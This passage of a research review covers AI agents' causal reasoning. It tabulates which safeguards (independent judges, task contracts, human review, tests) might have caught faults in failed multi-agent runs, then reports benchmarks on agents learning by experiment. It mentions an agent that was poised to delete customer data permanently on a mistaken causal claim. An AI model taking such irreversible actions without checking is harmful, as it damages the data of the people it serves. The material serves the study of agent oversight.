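In the shop, an agent that looked at different evidence, such as the staff's schedule, would have been much more likely to disagree than another sample from the same agent.

### Safeguards that might have reached real failures

Wang and colleagues traced the faults in 95 failed runs of cooperating agents. For each run, the annotating model also listed every safeguard that would have detected the error and could have acted on it, and named the most direct one.

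| Safeguard | Could have reached the failure | Most direct |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence | 74% | 11 runs |
| A task contract, which fixes the goal and the conditions for success at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% | 17 runs |
| A rule for ending runs that make no progress | 40% | 14 runs |
| Recorded sources for every stored claim | 38% | 20 runs |
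| Human review | 33% | None |
| Automated tests | 21% | 8 runs |

Wang and colleagues tested none of these safeguards, so the percentages are only a model's judgments about what might have happened. A safeguard in a position to catch an error may still miss it. The agents mostly left contrary evidence unused, and an independent judge would do better only if it looked for reasons to doubt the result.

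The ranking might be different for causal errors, which the study did not count separately. Recorded sources are most useful against invented facts, such as a phone number that no page contains, but the shop agent's claim about the feature had a good source in the log. An independent judge would have needed to open the traffic column to catch the mistake. Checking the environment would have helped if it meant switching the feature off for a while, but not if it meant confirming that it was on.

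A task contract could be more useful here than the table suggests, because the shop can write the test into it. The contract might allow the agent to remove something permanently only after naming two other explanations and reporting a result that would have been different if either were true. The agent would then have to consider traffic, or a similar explanation, before touching the customer data.

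### Agents that learn by intervening

Most of the agents in *ACED* that found a cause did so by experimenting, so it matters whether agents can learn to design better experiments. One test in *Causal Discovery Bench* suggests that better experiments make causes easier to identify. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified all the direct causes in 14 of 15 artificial worlds when it received experiments that held fixed every candidate cause except the one being tested, but in nine of the same 15 when the other candidates were free to change.

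In 15 further tasks, the model already had the causal diagram and only had to measure the effects, but it ran no controlled experiments on its own. Making the budget 125 times as large raised the share of runs in which agents found the right causes from 17% to 78%, but only 15% of the runs with the larger budget included a controlled experiment. When given written instructions in five steps, three models ran such experiments for the first time, although they still did worse than stronger models.

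*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents learn by watching with what they learn by intervening. An agent gets records of crystals whose properties, such as temperature and radiation, follow the same hidden equations. It can change the properties of one crystal and observe the result. It then has to predict the resonance frequency of another crystal and state which properties affect which.

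In worlds with six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time from records alone, but scored 0.47 out of 1 on the causal links. When it could also run experiments, its predictions were correct 80% of the time and its causal score rose to 0.80. If it were judged only on its predictions, it would look better without experiments.

Choosing the experiments seems to matter, as does seeing the results. When GPT-5-mini received a ready-made series of informative interventions in smaller worlds, its predictions improved to 90%, but its account of the causal links got worse.

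Many agents also stopped too early. Both successful and failed runs left about half of the allowed interventions unused, and failed runs ended with explanations that contradicted the agent's own data. Yang and colleagues added a step that required the agent to check its explanation against everything it had observed. This raised the share of correct predictions in the four-variable worlds from 48% to 60%. That is about six more successes, from at most 50 worlds of each size with one run in each, so the true gain could be considerably smaller or larger.

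The agent in Wu and Lu's study looks for observations that would distinguish between rival explanations. When several explanations fit the evidence, a program lists the combinations of causes that are compatible with the information the agent has, ranks them, and suggests what to observe next. The agent also keeps a running score for each causal relationship, which rises with supporting evidence and falls with contrary evidence. Proposing the same hypothesis again does not raise the score, which avoids one of the problems with voting.

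In the drone game from *CausalGame*, where the surviving drones give a misleading picture, this agent kept more drones alive on average than two standard agents using the same model. It won every run in both scenarios that contained a trap, but each scenario had only three runs. When Wu and Lu removed the program that compares explanations, they also removed the agent's causal memory, so either loss could have caused the drop in survival that followed.
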